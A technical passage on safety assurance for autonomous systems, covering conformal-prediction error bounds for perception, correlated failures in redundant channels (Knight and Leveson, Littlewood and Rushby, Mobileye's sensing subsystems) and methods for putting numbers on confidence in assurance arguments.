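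Coverage was 97.5%, so the racing car broke a limit in 2.5% of runs, half the rate the method permits. Geng and colleagues suggest that the union bound over regions is the likely cause. If the same runs break limits in several regions, the sum of the shares counts them more than once. Some runs may also never enter some of the nine regions. For the mountain car, by contrast, the union bound was nearly tight. Its seven equal shares permit failures in about 4.7% of runs after rounding, and 4.8% of the test runs broke a limit.

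The controller makes the proof much harder. When the possible readings include both positive and negative values, the car might steer either way, so the calculation splits into two branches. To stop the number of branches from growing exponentially, Geng and colleagues group branches whose sets have nearby midpoints and enclose each group in one larger set. The proof remains valid because the larger set contains every state in the original sets, but it also contains states the car cannot reach.

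| Maximum branches per step | Computation (hours) | Proved distance from walls (cm) | Total area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 | 9.0 | 3.89 |
| 50 | 74 | 19.9 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 109 | 20.95 | 2.61 |
| 300 | 212.5 | 20.95 | 2.456 |
| 500 | 336 | 20.95 | 2.446 |

Capping the number of branches at 100 instead of 500 gives the same proved distance to the wall in a third of the time, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branching.

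### What the 95% averages over

The guarantee from conformal prediction is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. They collect only one, and the limits from that set may cover more or less than 95% of new runs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration runs, the true coverage is below 95% for 43.6% of calibration sets. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, give an example with 30 calibration scores and a target of 90%, where the true coverage is below 85% for about 15% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 4%.

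More data reduce this variation. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of the coverage is about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. For a single limit from 1,500 runs, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.56 percentage points. The true coverage is still below target nearly half the time, though usually by a small amount. ScenicProver's rules require a bound with a stated confidence level, so they cannot use the 95% coverage figure directly.

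One way to obtain that confidence is to choose a larger limit. With 1,500 runs, the ordinary method takes the 75th largest error. To cover 95% of new runs at 99.9% confidence, engineers would have to take roughly the 50th largest. With seven equal regions, they would have to set every limit to the largest error seen in its region. These larger limits would make the computed sets grow. In Huang and colleagues' linear example, at 95% confidence, this kind of correction increased the final set's volume by 27% with 100 calibration runs and by 6% with 1,000.

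Engineers can also keep the limits and count how many fresh test runs stay within them. In the seven-region mountain car, 95.2% of the 2,000 runs, or 1,904, stayed within the limits, and the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a lower bound of about 93.5% at 99.9% confidence. For the racing car, 1,950 runs give a lower bound of about 96.2%, which is higher than the original 95% and has a separate confidence. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, recommend counting when engineers want a tight bound with few assumptions. In their experiment with 1,500 fresh samples, counting gave an average upper bound of 2.26% on a set's failure probability, compared with 2.80% for conformal prediction. Part of the difference comes from a correction they had to add before using the observed count, because conformal prediction needs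 the failure rate in advance. Conformal prediction is more useful for choosing the size of a set than for checking an existing one.

### A new controller needs new data

All the calibration runs used the same controller as the proof. A different controller changes how long the car spends in each region, and so changes the largest error it is likely to encounter there. Suppose 0.1% of readings in a region exceed the error limit, independently of each other. A car that crosses the region in 5 steps gets at least one such reading in 0.5% of runs, while one that takes 50 steps does so in 4.9%. The taxiway table avoids this problem by recording error rates per reading, but it assumes that errors are independent.

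*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a pedestrian who reacts to a self-driving car. Bounds on the pedestrian's movement that engineers calibrate while the car drives slowly may be wrong once it drives faster. The paper's remedy is to calculate how much a change in the car's plan can alter the pedestrian's path and enlarge the bound by that amount. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar margin when engineers update a controller. Both methods require a known limit on how strongly the outcome depends on the controller, which would be hard to establish for a camera and a neural network.

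Without such a correction, coverage can fall far below its target. When Huang and colleagues changed the controller and the starting states, sets calibrated directly on a system's recorded states by two different methods contained only 66.7% and 11.3% of new runs, although the target was 95%. Sets based on a fitted model's prediction errors still contained practically all the new runs, because the model was accurate and the random noise in the system does not depend on the controller. Camera errors, however, depend on where the controller takes the car. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) addresses this problem for robot navigation by calibrating perception to allow for changes in the planner and in the places the robot visits.

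### Is the proof better than counting failures?

For a claim about a single distance, the 2,000 test runs of the racing car would give at least as strong a bound without the proof. The proof shows that a car can come closer than 20.95 cm to a wall only if a perception error exceeds its limit, which happened in about 50 of the runs. If the simulation follows the equations in the proof, only those runs could have come that close. Counting the runs that did would give a lower bound of at least 96.2%, at 99.9% confidence, on the probability that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls. If none did, the bound would be 99.66%.

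Engineers could also apply conformal prediction directly to the distances, sorting the 2,000 runs by how close the car came to a wall. A new run exceeds the 100th smallest distance with probability 95%, averaged over samples of 2,000 runs. At most 50 runs came closer than 20.95 cm, so this distance is at least 20.95 cm and probably larger. Neither calculation requires equations of motion, regions or 212 hours of computation.

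The proof is more useful when engineers have several questions about the same car, because its sets support every claim about the car's position at once with the same 95% confidence. A tester who picks the most favourable of many claims after looking at the runs has to correct the confidence for that choice.

The proof also covers patterns of error that never occurred in the test runs. If a worn sensor starts erring in the same direction at every step, the old count of safe runs may no longer apply, but the proof still holds as long as the errors stay within their limits. After retraining the perception network, engineers can keep the proof and need only check, with new runs of the complete car, whether the new errors stay within the old limits.

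## Redundant channels: when failure probabilities can be multiplied

None of the bounds in the examples so far comes close to the one failure in a billion that aviation requires. Engineers who claim such figures usually rely on redundancy, in which several channels do the same job and the system fails only if more than one of them fails at once. Suppose either of two channels can bring a system to a safe state, and each fails on one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). If the failures are independent, both channels fail on one demand in a million. Given independence, showing that the pair meets this figure takes about 6,900 failure-free demands per channel, compared with about 6.9 million if the pair is tested as a whole.

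Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities gives a lower figure than for one channel only because the channels are assumed to fail independently. The union bound made that assumption unnecessary for contracts that must all hold, but it doesn't do so when only one of the channels has to work. If nobody knows how the failures are related, both channels might fail on exactly the same demands, and the pair would then be no better than one channel.

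### Programs that fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

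The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded in 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict. The published counts for individual pairs vary enormously:

| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
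| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |

Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently. But program 20 failed every time program 8 did, even though the two came from different universities, so adding program 20 as a backup for program 8 would not have prevented any failures.

Redundancy still helped on average. Based on the published totals, a randomly chosen program failed in about 700 tests per million, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair failed in about 13. The pair's joint failure rate was about 50 times lower than a single program's, but 36 times higher than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs that failed on the same test had not always made the same mistake.

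About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear on this, so a better specification would not have prevented the mistake. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not hold for other applications, and that it did not make multiple versions useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

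Channels can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two channels fails on 10% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both channels fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying the two averages.

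AI has revived interest in writing multiple versions of a program by making code cheap to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The main obstacle had been the cost of writing the same program several times. But AI may well make the versions' failures more dependent, since versions from one language model, or from models trained on similar text, could easily reflect the same misunderstanding.

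### One complex channel and one simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply two small probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

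Channel A is the complex one and channel B is the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however many demands it receives. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect. If many teams built B by the same process, $p_B$ would be the share of the resulting versions that contained at least one critical fault.

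For the system to fail on a demand, both channels must fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le \Pr(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = \Pr(A \text{ fails}\mid B \text{ is imperfect})\; p_B = p_A\, p_B .$$

The inequality allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The last equality assumes that A's failure on this demand is independent of B's imperfection, which is much easier to defend than assuming that the two channels fail independently. A hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether B contains a fault. Once $p_A$ is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next random demand.

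With $p_A$ at one in 1,000 and $p_B$ at one in 100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. If the one in 100 were instead B's failure rate, then without independence we could conclude only that both channels fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

The one in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails through a design fault. In the remaining 1%, B is imperfect and the system might fail as often as A does, once in 1,000 demands. This is an advantage over long periods, because the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 demands is at most 1%, compared with 9.5% for a system with a constant failure rate of one in 100,000 demands. But building more copies of the plant doesn't spread the risk, because they would all share any design fault in B.

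Tests can establish $p_A$, but $p_B$ has to come from judgement. The main evidence is a proof, with reasons to think that the specification describes the critical failures correctly and that the proof covers what was built. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, though they admit that nobody has experience assessing such a number. A single failure in testing would show that B is imperfect, and B would then have to be replaced.

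### Uncertainty about both numbers

An assessor knows neither $p_A$ nor $p_B$ exactly, and the same discovery can change both estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the system must do:

| | Probability | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements understood | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Requirements misunderstood | 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

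The average of $p_A$ is 0.109% and the average of $p_B$ is 1.09%. Multiplying these averages gives about one failure in 84,000 demands. The correct figure is the average of the product $p_A p_B$, about one in 10,000, which is more than eight times as high. The first step avoided the dependence between failures, but the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are still dependent.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a dependence is something the channels have in common, such as a shared mechanism or an interpretation of the requirements. They collect all doubts of this kind into one probability, $C$, and assume that the system is certain to fail if any of them is justified. The bound becomes

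$$C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B ,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average values when there is no common problem. In their example, $C$ is one in 100,000, $P_A$ one in 1,000 and $P_B$ one in 100, which gives about two failures in 100,000 demands.

This treatment is very cautious. In the table above, a misunderstanding raises the failure probability to one in 1,000, but it counts as certain failure in the formula, which gives a bound above 10%. The method is therefore useful only when $C$ is tiny, and assessors may be reluctant to claim a value that small. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends claiming a probability no lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause failure. With $C$ at that limit, improving $P_A$ and $P_B$ to one in 10,000 each reduces their product to one in 100 million, but the bound stays at about one in 100,000.

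Another option is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts", as Littlewood and Rushby describe work by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. The doubts add by the union bound, so this holds however the beliefs about $p_A$ and $p_B$ are related. It does not limit the failure probability in the other 15% of cases, which can dominate the average.

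*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) shows how strongly the system's average failure probability depends on the cases in which an assessor's doubts are justified. In its example, the assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that B meets its standard with probability at least 99%. With only these beliefs, the average failure probability could be as high as 5%, because both doubts might be justified at once and the system might then always fail. If the assessor is also certain that $p_A$ is at most one in 1,000 and that B falls short of its standard with probability at most one in 10, the bound drops to about five in a million, almost all of it from the 5% of cases in which both probabilities are at these limits.

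### Nearly perfect channels

The standard in that example was slightly weaker than perfection. Zhao and colleagues call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is at most some very small number $\varepsilon$. They would choose $\varepsilon$ so that failures are unlikely during the system's life. A reactor protection system that meets two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of no failure if $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000. With $p_B$ now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

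$$\varepsilon\,(1-p_B) + p_A\, p_B .$$

The first term covers a quasi-perfect B that fails anyway, and the second is the same product as before.

Zhao and colleagues made the change because tests can never fully confirm that a channel is perfect. A channel that has run for years without failing might be perfect, or it might fail once in a billion demands. The next table uses one of their examples, in which the assessor initially expects B's development process to produce a perfect channel at least 90% of the time. In this example, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $p_A$ is one in 10,000, and the system bounds hold with at least 85% confidence.

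| Failure-free tests of B | B may be imperfect | System bound | B may not be quasi-perfect | System bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7 in a million | 4.7% | 5.7 in a million |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.8 in a million | 2.5% | 3.5 in a million |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 2.8 in a million | 0.0001% | 1.0 in a million |

After 100,000 tests the probability of imperfection stops falling, while the probability that B is not quasi-perfect is close to zero by 10 million. But by the formula for failure-free runs, 10 million clean tests alone show with 99.9% confidence that B fails on fewer than 0.7 demands in a million. This bound is better than the last row of the table and requires neither channel A nor any prior beliefs. In this example, then, quasi-perfection improves on perfection only after so many tests that the assessor no longer needs either. At 100,000 tests the two-channel argument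 does help, since the tests alone give a bound of only 19 in a million at 85% confidence, but the improvement depends on the initial 90%.

### A learned controller with a proved filter

A car's learned controller resembles channel A, and a proved safety filter, such as the throttle filter in the braking example, resembles channel B. Littlewood and Rushby analyse a similar design for aircraft, in which a simple monitor watches a complex operational channel. If the controller issues a dangerous command in one run in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the filter's logic is imperfect, the product rule gives one failure in 100,000 runs.

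In the braking example, however, the controller and the filter use the same distance reading. If the car ahead is 12 metres away and the reading is 55, the controller accelerates and the filter sees no reason to intervene. The filter has done exactly what its proof guarantees. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, $M$, for failures of shared mechanisms:

$$M + p_A\,p_B .$$

If the reading is dangerously wrong in one run in 1,000, the total is 1.01 failures per 1,000 runs. The filter removes nearly all of the controller's mistakes but none of the sensor's, so reducing the doubt about the filter's logic from 1% to 0.01% would barely change the total.

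Giving the filter its own sensor removes the shared mechanism, but the product rule still applies only to the filter's logic. A camera with a neural network will sometimes be wrong, so nobody can claim it is perfect. The system now also fails whenever the controller and the filter's sensor err in the same run. If each errs in one run in 1,000, the rate at which both err could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000, and it is one in a million only if the errors are independent. Littlewood and Rushby make the same point about monitors in general, arguing that how well a monitored quantity reflects the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so it has a reliability and cannot be perfect.

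Two aircraft incidents show the problem. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from the angle-of-attack data. The algorithm had no independently designed backup. In 1997 an American Airlines A300 went into a series of stalls and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates that high as evidence of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

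That second incident was also a false alarm, a risk that every monitor adds. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash. *Certified Control* goes further and argues that a classic run-time monitor is insufficient for autonomous vehicles. It proposes a different architecture and tests it on detecting obstacles by laser and following lanes by camera.

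### Three sensing subsystems

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, multiplies the failure probabilities of channels that all use fallible sensing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at one per million hours and aims for one per billion. Testing the sensing system directly would take more than a billion hours, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper instead proposes building three sensing subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

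The vote misses a danger if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each subsystem has a dangerous miss with probability at most $p$ per hour, and any given pair misses together with probability at most $c\,p^2$. The factor $c$ is 1 if misses are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. There are three pairs, so by the union bound

$$\Pr(\text{the vote misses}) \le 3\,c\,p^2 .$$

The same bound applies to "ghosts", detections of dangers that are not there, which can cause needless braking. For misses alone, with $c = 1$, a rate of one in a billion requires $p$ to be about 1.8 in 100,000. At 99.9% confidence, each subsystem then needs about 380,000 hours without a miss, compared with 6.9 billion for the system as a whole. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a figure on the order of 100,000 hours. That many hours without a miss would give about 84% confidence that one subsystem meets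 the required $p$.

They give reasons to expect a small $c$, though they do not claim that the subsystems are fully independent. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can cause it to make errors, and these objects seldom affect a camera. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lasers, but in such weather a camera tends to miss objects while a laser tends to detect objects that aren't there. The vote also makes the car slow down when the affected subsystems signal that high speeds would be dangerous.

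Weather alone would probably not ruin the argument. Suppose that in one hour in 100 the weather makes every subsystem 50 times as likely to miss, but the misses are otherwise independent. Then $c$ is about 12. The engineers can compensate by making each subsystem about 3.4 times as reliable, which takes 3.4 times as much testing.

### If a few failures have the same cause

A cause that makes all three subsystems miss at once is much more damaging. It might be an object that none of the development teams thought of, or an error in the ground-truth labels they all used. The next table keeps $p$ at 1.8 in 100,000 and assumes that the remaining misses are independent.

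| Share of each subsystem's misses common to all three | Misses by the vote per billion hours | 
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 19 |
| 1% | 184 |
| 10% | 1,827 |

If 1% of misses are common to all three subsystems, the system's miss rate is nearly 200 times its target. To meet the target of one miss in a billion hours, each subsystem would have to miss less than once in 10 million hours, and showing that takes 69 million hours without a miss. A 1% share is plausible. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the failures that programs 3 and 20 had in common made up 14% of one program's failures and 35% of the other's.

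Engineers could measure the overlap by comparing misses, but a subsystem that passes Mobileye's proposed test of 380,000 hours without a miss provides none to compare. Showing with 99.9% confidence that less than 1% of misses are common would take about 690 misses with no common one among them, or some 38 million hours of driving at the required $p$. Even that would not be enough, because common misses alone reach the complete system's target failure rate once they make up one in 18,000 misses. Ruling out that share takes 6.9 billion hours, the same as testing the complete system.

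Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates. They did not find the subjective arguments for independence strong enough to take it as an axiom either. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, let the assessor be unsure, and ask for the probability that the channels fail together no more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000. An assessor who is 99% confident that the dependence is no worse than independence must still allow a 1% chance that whenever one channel fails, the other does too. The average failure rate of the system could then be 11 in a million demands,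 compared with one in a million under independence.

Early versions of the subsystems could provide evidence with less driving, since they fail more often and all the sensors can record the same drives. If two early versions rarely missed the same object across thousands of misses, that would at least rule out many shared faults. The result might not hold for later versions, because engineers remove the easy faults first, and Knight and Leveson suspected that shared faults are more likely to survive testing.

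### Mobileye's current position

Mobileye's design now has two main subsystems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and laser, and each can drive a car alone. Mobileye still states in its safety methodology that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. Each subsystem also has some internal redundancy. For instance, the camera subsystem detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between cameras.

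Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the common practice of merging all sensor data into one picture of the surroundings, which it says would require hundreds of millions of hours of validation after each software update. With separate subsystems, Mobileye expects to need only tens of thousands. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also argues that three sensors feeding one picture overlap but are not independent. In Mobileye's *AV safety demands True Redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time. Both phones could still fail together from a shared cause, such as getting wet in the same pocket.

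For two independent subsystems, a target of one miss in a billion hours requires each to miss at most once in about 32,000 hours, in line with the "tens of thousands". Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 220,000 hours without a miss for each subsystem. If either subsystem can make the car brake, the other cannot outvote a false detection, so their false alarm rates add up, whereas the vote among three kept both misses and false alarms low.

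More recently Mobileye has added a third element. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* describes a January 2025 talk by Shashua about a design with a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, which can fail only if at least two subsystems fail. Mobileye reserves this redundancy for rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce. It deals separately with errors that are easy to reproduce on a test track, and with unreasonable risks such as failing to see a baby lying on the road. This partly answers the objection about common causes, because engineers can find an object that defeats every subsystem each time by staging it, if they think to stage it.

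The company has also changed its statistical requirement. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the time between failures to be at least as long as for human drivers, and the system must also eliminate unreasonable risk. Common causes are less of a problem with a human-level target. If the target is one fatal error in a million hours, two independent subsystems may each fail once in 1,000 hours. If 1% of those failures are common to both, the system's failure rate is 11 times the target, compared with about 300 times for a pair designed to meet a target of one in a billion. Direct testing, which requires no assumption about independence, also becomes conceivable. It would take 6.9 million hours without a fatal error, which 23,000 cars could complete in a year by driving 300 hours each.

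## Putting numbers on doubt about the argument itself

Every bound in the preceding examples depends on an argument that could itself be wrong. Engineers may state a contract badly, forget a hazard or trust a false guarantee, and none of these mistakes changes the calculated figure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, include this possibility in an estimate of the overall risk:

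$$R = P_{ok}\,R_{ok} + (1-P_{ok})\,R_{\neg ok} .$$

Here $P_{ok}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $R_{ok}$ is the risk if it is correct, and $R_{\neg ok}$ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose an argument's conclusion is that a drone fails once in a million flights. An assessor is 99% sure of the argument, and thinks the drone would fail once in 1,000 flights if the argument were wrong. The overall rate is then about 11 failures in a million flights. About 10 of these come from the 1% doubt, and more simulation can reduce only the other one.

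$P_{ok}$ is a degree of belief, so nobody can measure it by counting runs. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to calculate it from the assurance case, usually by giving each piece of evidence a number and passing the numbers up to the top claim.

### What a node contains

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and reviewing assurance cases. An argument consists of small steps, each with a parent claim, the subclaims that support it and usually a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. A step about the laser in the braking example might look like this:

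| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Parent claim | The laser measures distance to within 0.1 m in clear weather |
| Subclaim | The laser's readings were within 0.1 m throughout a track test |
| Sideclaim | The track's reference instrument is accurate, and the test covered the distances at which the car brakes |
| Evidence for the subclaim | The test log |

Engineers infer the parent claim from a subclaim about what they measured. The simplest way to calculate confidence in the parent claim is to multiply. If an assessor is 80% confident in the subclaim and 90% confident in the sideclaim, and thinks the inference preserves 95% of that confidence, then confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68.4%.

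### Passing belief through a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements with arrows showing which depend on which. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it. When new evidence arrives, software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the statements.

Take the laser again, with invented numbers. Before any test, the assessor gives the guarantee an 80% chance of being true. There is a 10% chance that the reference instrument is faulty in a way that makes every laser pass. With a sound instrument, a laser that meets its guarantee always passes, and one that doesn't still passes 10% of the time. A bad laser therefore passes with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 19%. After one pass, the probability that the guarantee is true is

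$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\times 0.19} = 95.5\% .$$

| Tests passed | Belief in the guarantee |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One | 95.5% |
| Two, with the same instrument | 97.3% |
| Two, with separate instruments | 99.1% |
| Any number, with the same instrument | At most 97.6% |

The next claim up may also require that the formula in a proof describes a median filter. If the assessor independently gives that a 95% chance, belief in that next claim after two tests with the same instrument is 0.973 × 0.95, or about 92.4%.

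The network shows how much a shared instrument limits the value of repeated tests, an effect that multiplying confidences step by step would miss. However, someone has to notice the shared instrument and add it to the network. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that argument diagrams don't record such dependencies, so software can't derive a useful network from the diagram alone.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

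A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. Subjective logic separates the two cases by giving each claim an opinion, which consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, with $b+d+u=1$. After $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it, the usual formulas are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

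| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 for, 5 against | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 500 for, 500 against | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 |

The assessor turns an opinion into a single probability by adding part of the uncertainty, normally half, to the belief. Adding half gives 50% for all three rows.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign an operation on opinions to each kind of link in an argument:

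| Link in the argument | Operation |
|---|---|
| Evidence or a subclaim supports a claim | Deduction, from one opinion about the claim if the support is true and another if it is false |
| A claim depends on an assumption | The same deduction, or the claim stays explicitly conditional |
| All subclaims must be true | Multiplication, a version of "and" |
| One true subclaim is enough | Co-multiplication, a version of "or" |
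| Independent sources support one claim | Fusion, which pools their evidence |

In their worked example, a system has two hazards, and either of two measures is enough to control the second. The evidence for these measures has opinions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), in the order belief, disbelief, uncertainty. Each supporting link keeps 95% of the belief, turns the rest into uncertainty and passes all the disbelief on. The calculation then runs as follows:

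1. The claims that the two measures work get (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) and (0.57, 0.30, 0.13).
2. One working measure is enough, so the combined belief is 0.76 + 0.57 − 0.76 × 0.57, or 0.90. Disbelief falls to 0.05.
3. Another link reduces the belief, so "the second hazard is under control" gets (0.85, 0.05, 0.10).
4. The first hazard has (0.82, 0, 0.18). Both hazards must be under control, and after a final link the top claim gets (0.74, 0.05, 0.21).

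Even with perfect evidence, the top belief would be 0.86, because each link reduces belief by 5%. The strength assigned to the links can therefore matter as much as the evidence, and the 95% used here was chosen for illustration.

Herd and colleagues define how to calculate an opinion for a whole argument, but they don't prove how the result relates to the truth of the top claim or test whether claims with a belief of 0.74 turn out true more often than claims with 0.5. Multiplication, co-multiplication and fusion also require independent evidence, which engineers often lack, for example when several performance measures come from one dataset. They leave dependent evidence to future work. Practitioners would also need a systematic way to choose the two opinions that every link requires.

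### The NASA counterexamples

Earlier methods had similar gaps. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA memorandum with a journal version in 2017. Five methods used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. The other six used opinions from subjective logic or related theories of evidence, chiefly Dempster–Shafer theory, which also leaves some belief uncommitted.

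For each method, Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the inventors' own example. They then changed the evidence or the system in a way that either should clearly affect confidence or should not, and recalculated. Wherever possible they kept the inventors' weights and rules, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on misuse. They found implausible results for nine methods. Two of the remaining three had no reproducible example, and the third had an unsuitable one.

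One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method that averages over hazards. With 21 hazards, all reasonably well controlled, the claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard scores 0.801. If the proof for one hazard turns out to have used the wrong premises, the score falls only to 0.765. If operating records instead show that another hazard occurs far too often, the score falls to 0.777. The method would accept the argument in all three cases.

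The score also depends on how engineers count hazards. If they combine 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, the score falls from 0.765 to 0.555, although the system and the evidence are the same. Graydon and Holloway report 0.079 because they divided by 21 instead of 3, and they conclude that the method would now reject the argument. At 0.555, the argument would probably still pass the method's informal test.

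Methods that multiply confidence values have the opposite problem. In one example, the assessor is certain that four hazards are under control and has "very high" confidence about 13 others and "high" confidence about another three, but the method returns "very low" confidence that the system is safe.

Two other counterexamples are closer to the doubts that a ScenicProver bound leaves out. In a Bayesian network method, the original example gives 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete and 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway lower confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety falls only to 86.4%. Another method rates a hazard log by whether someone independent checked it and whether there is information about the staff's competence, so the work of two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could get the highest rating.

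Only two of the methods came with an empirical assessment. For the first, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. For the second, an experiment with 31 master's students found that the method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students differed from themselves when they repeated a judgement. However, the researchers had used the same data to set the method's parameters.

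A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method could still be useful. To find out, they propose testing whether different assessors get similar results for the same argument, whether different sound arguments for one system get similar results, and whether, over many systems, those given low confidence have more accidents.

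### Logic and objections before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence in an argument only after it has passed two checks. Reviewers first check that each parent claim follows logically from its subclaims and sideclaim. They also look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim or an inference might be wrong. The engineers must answer each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible.

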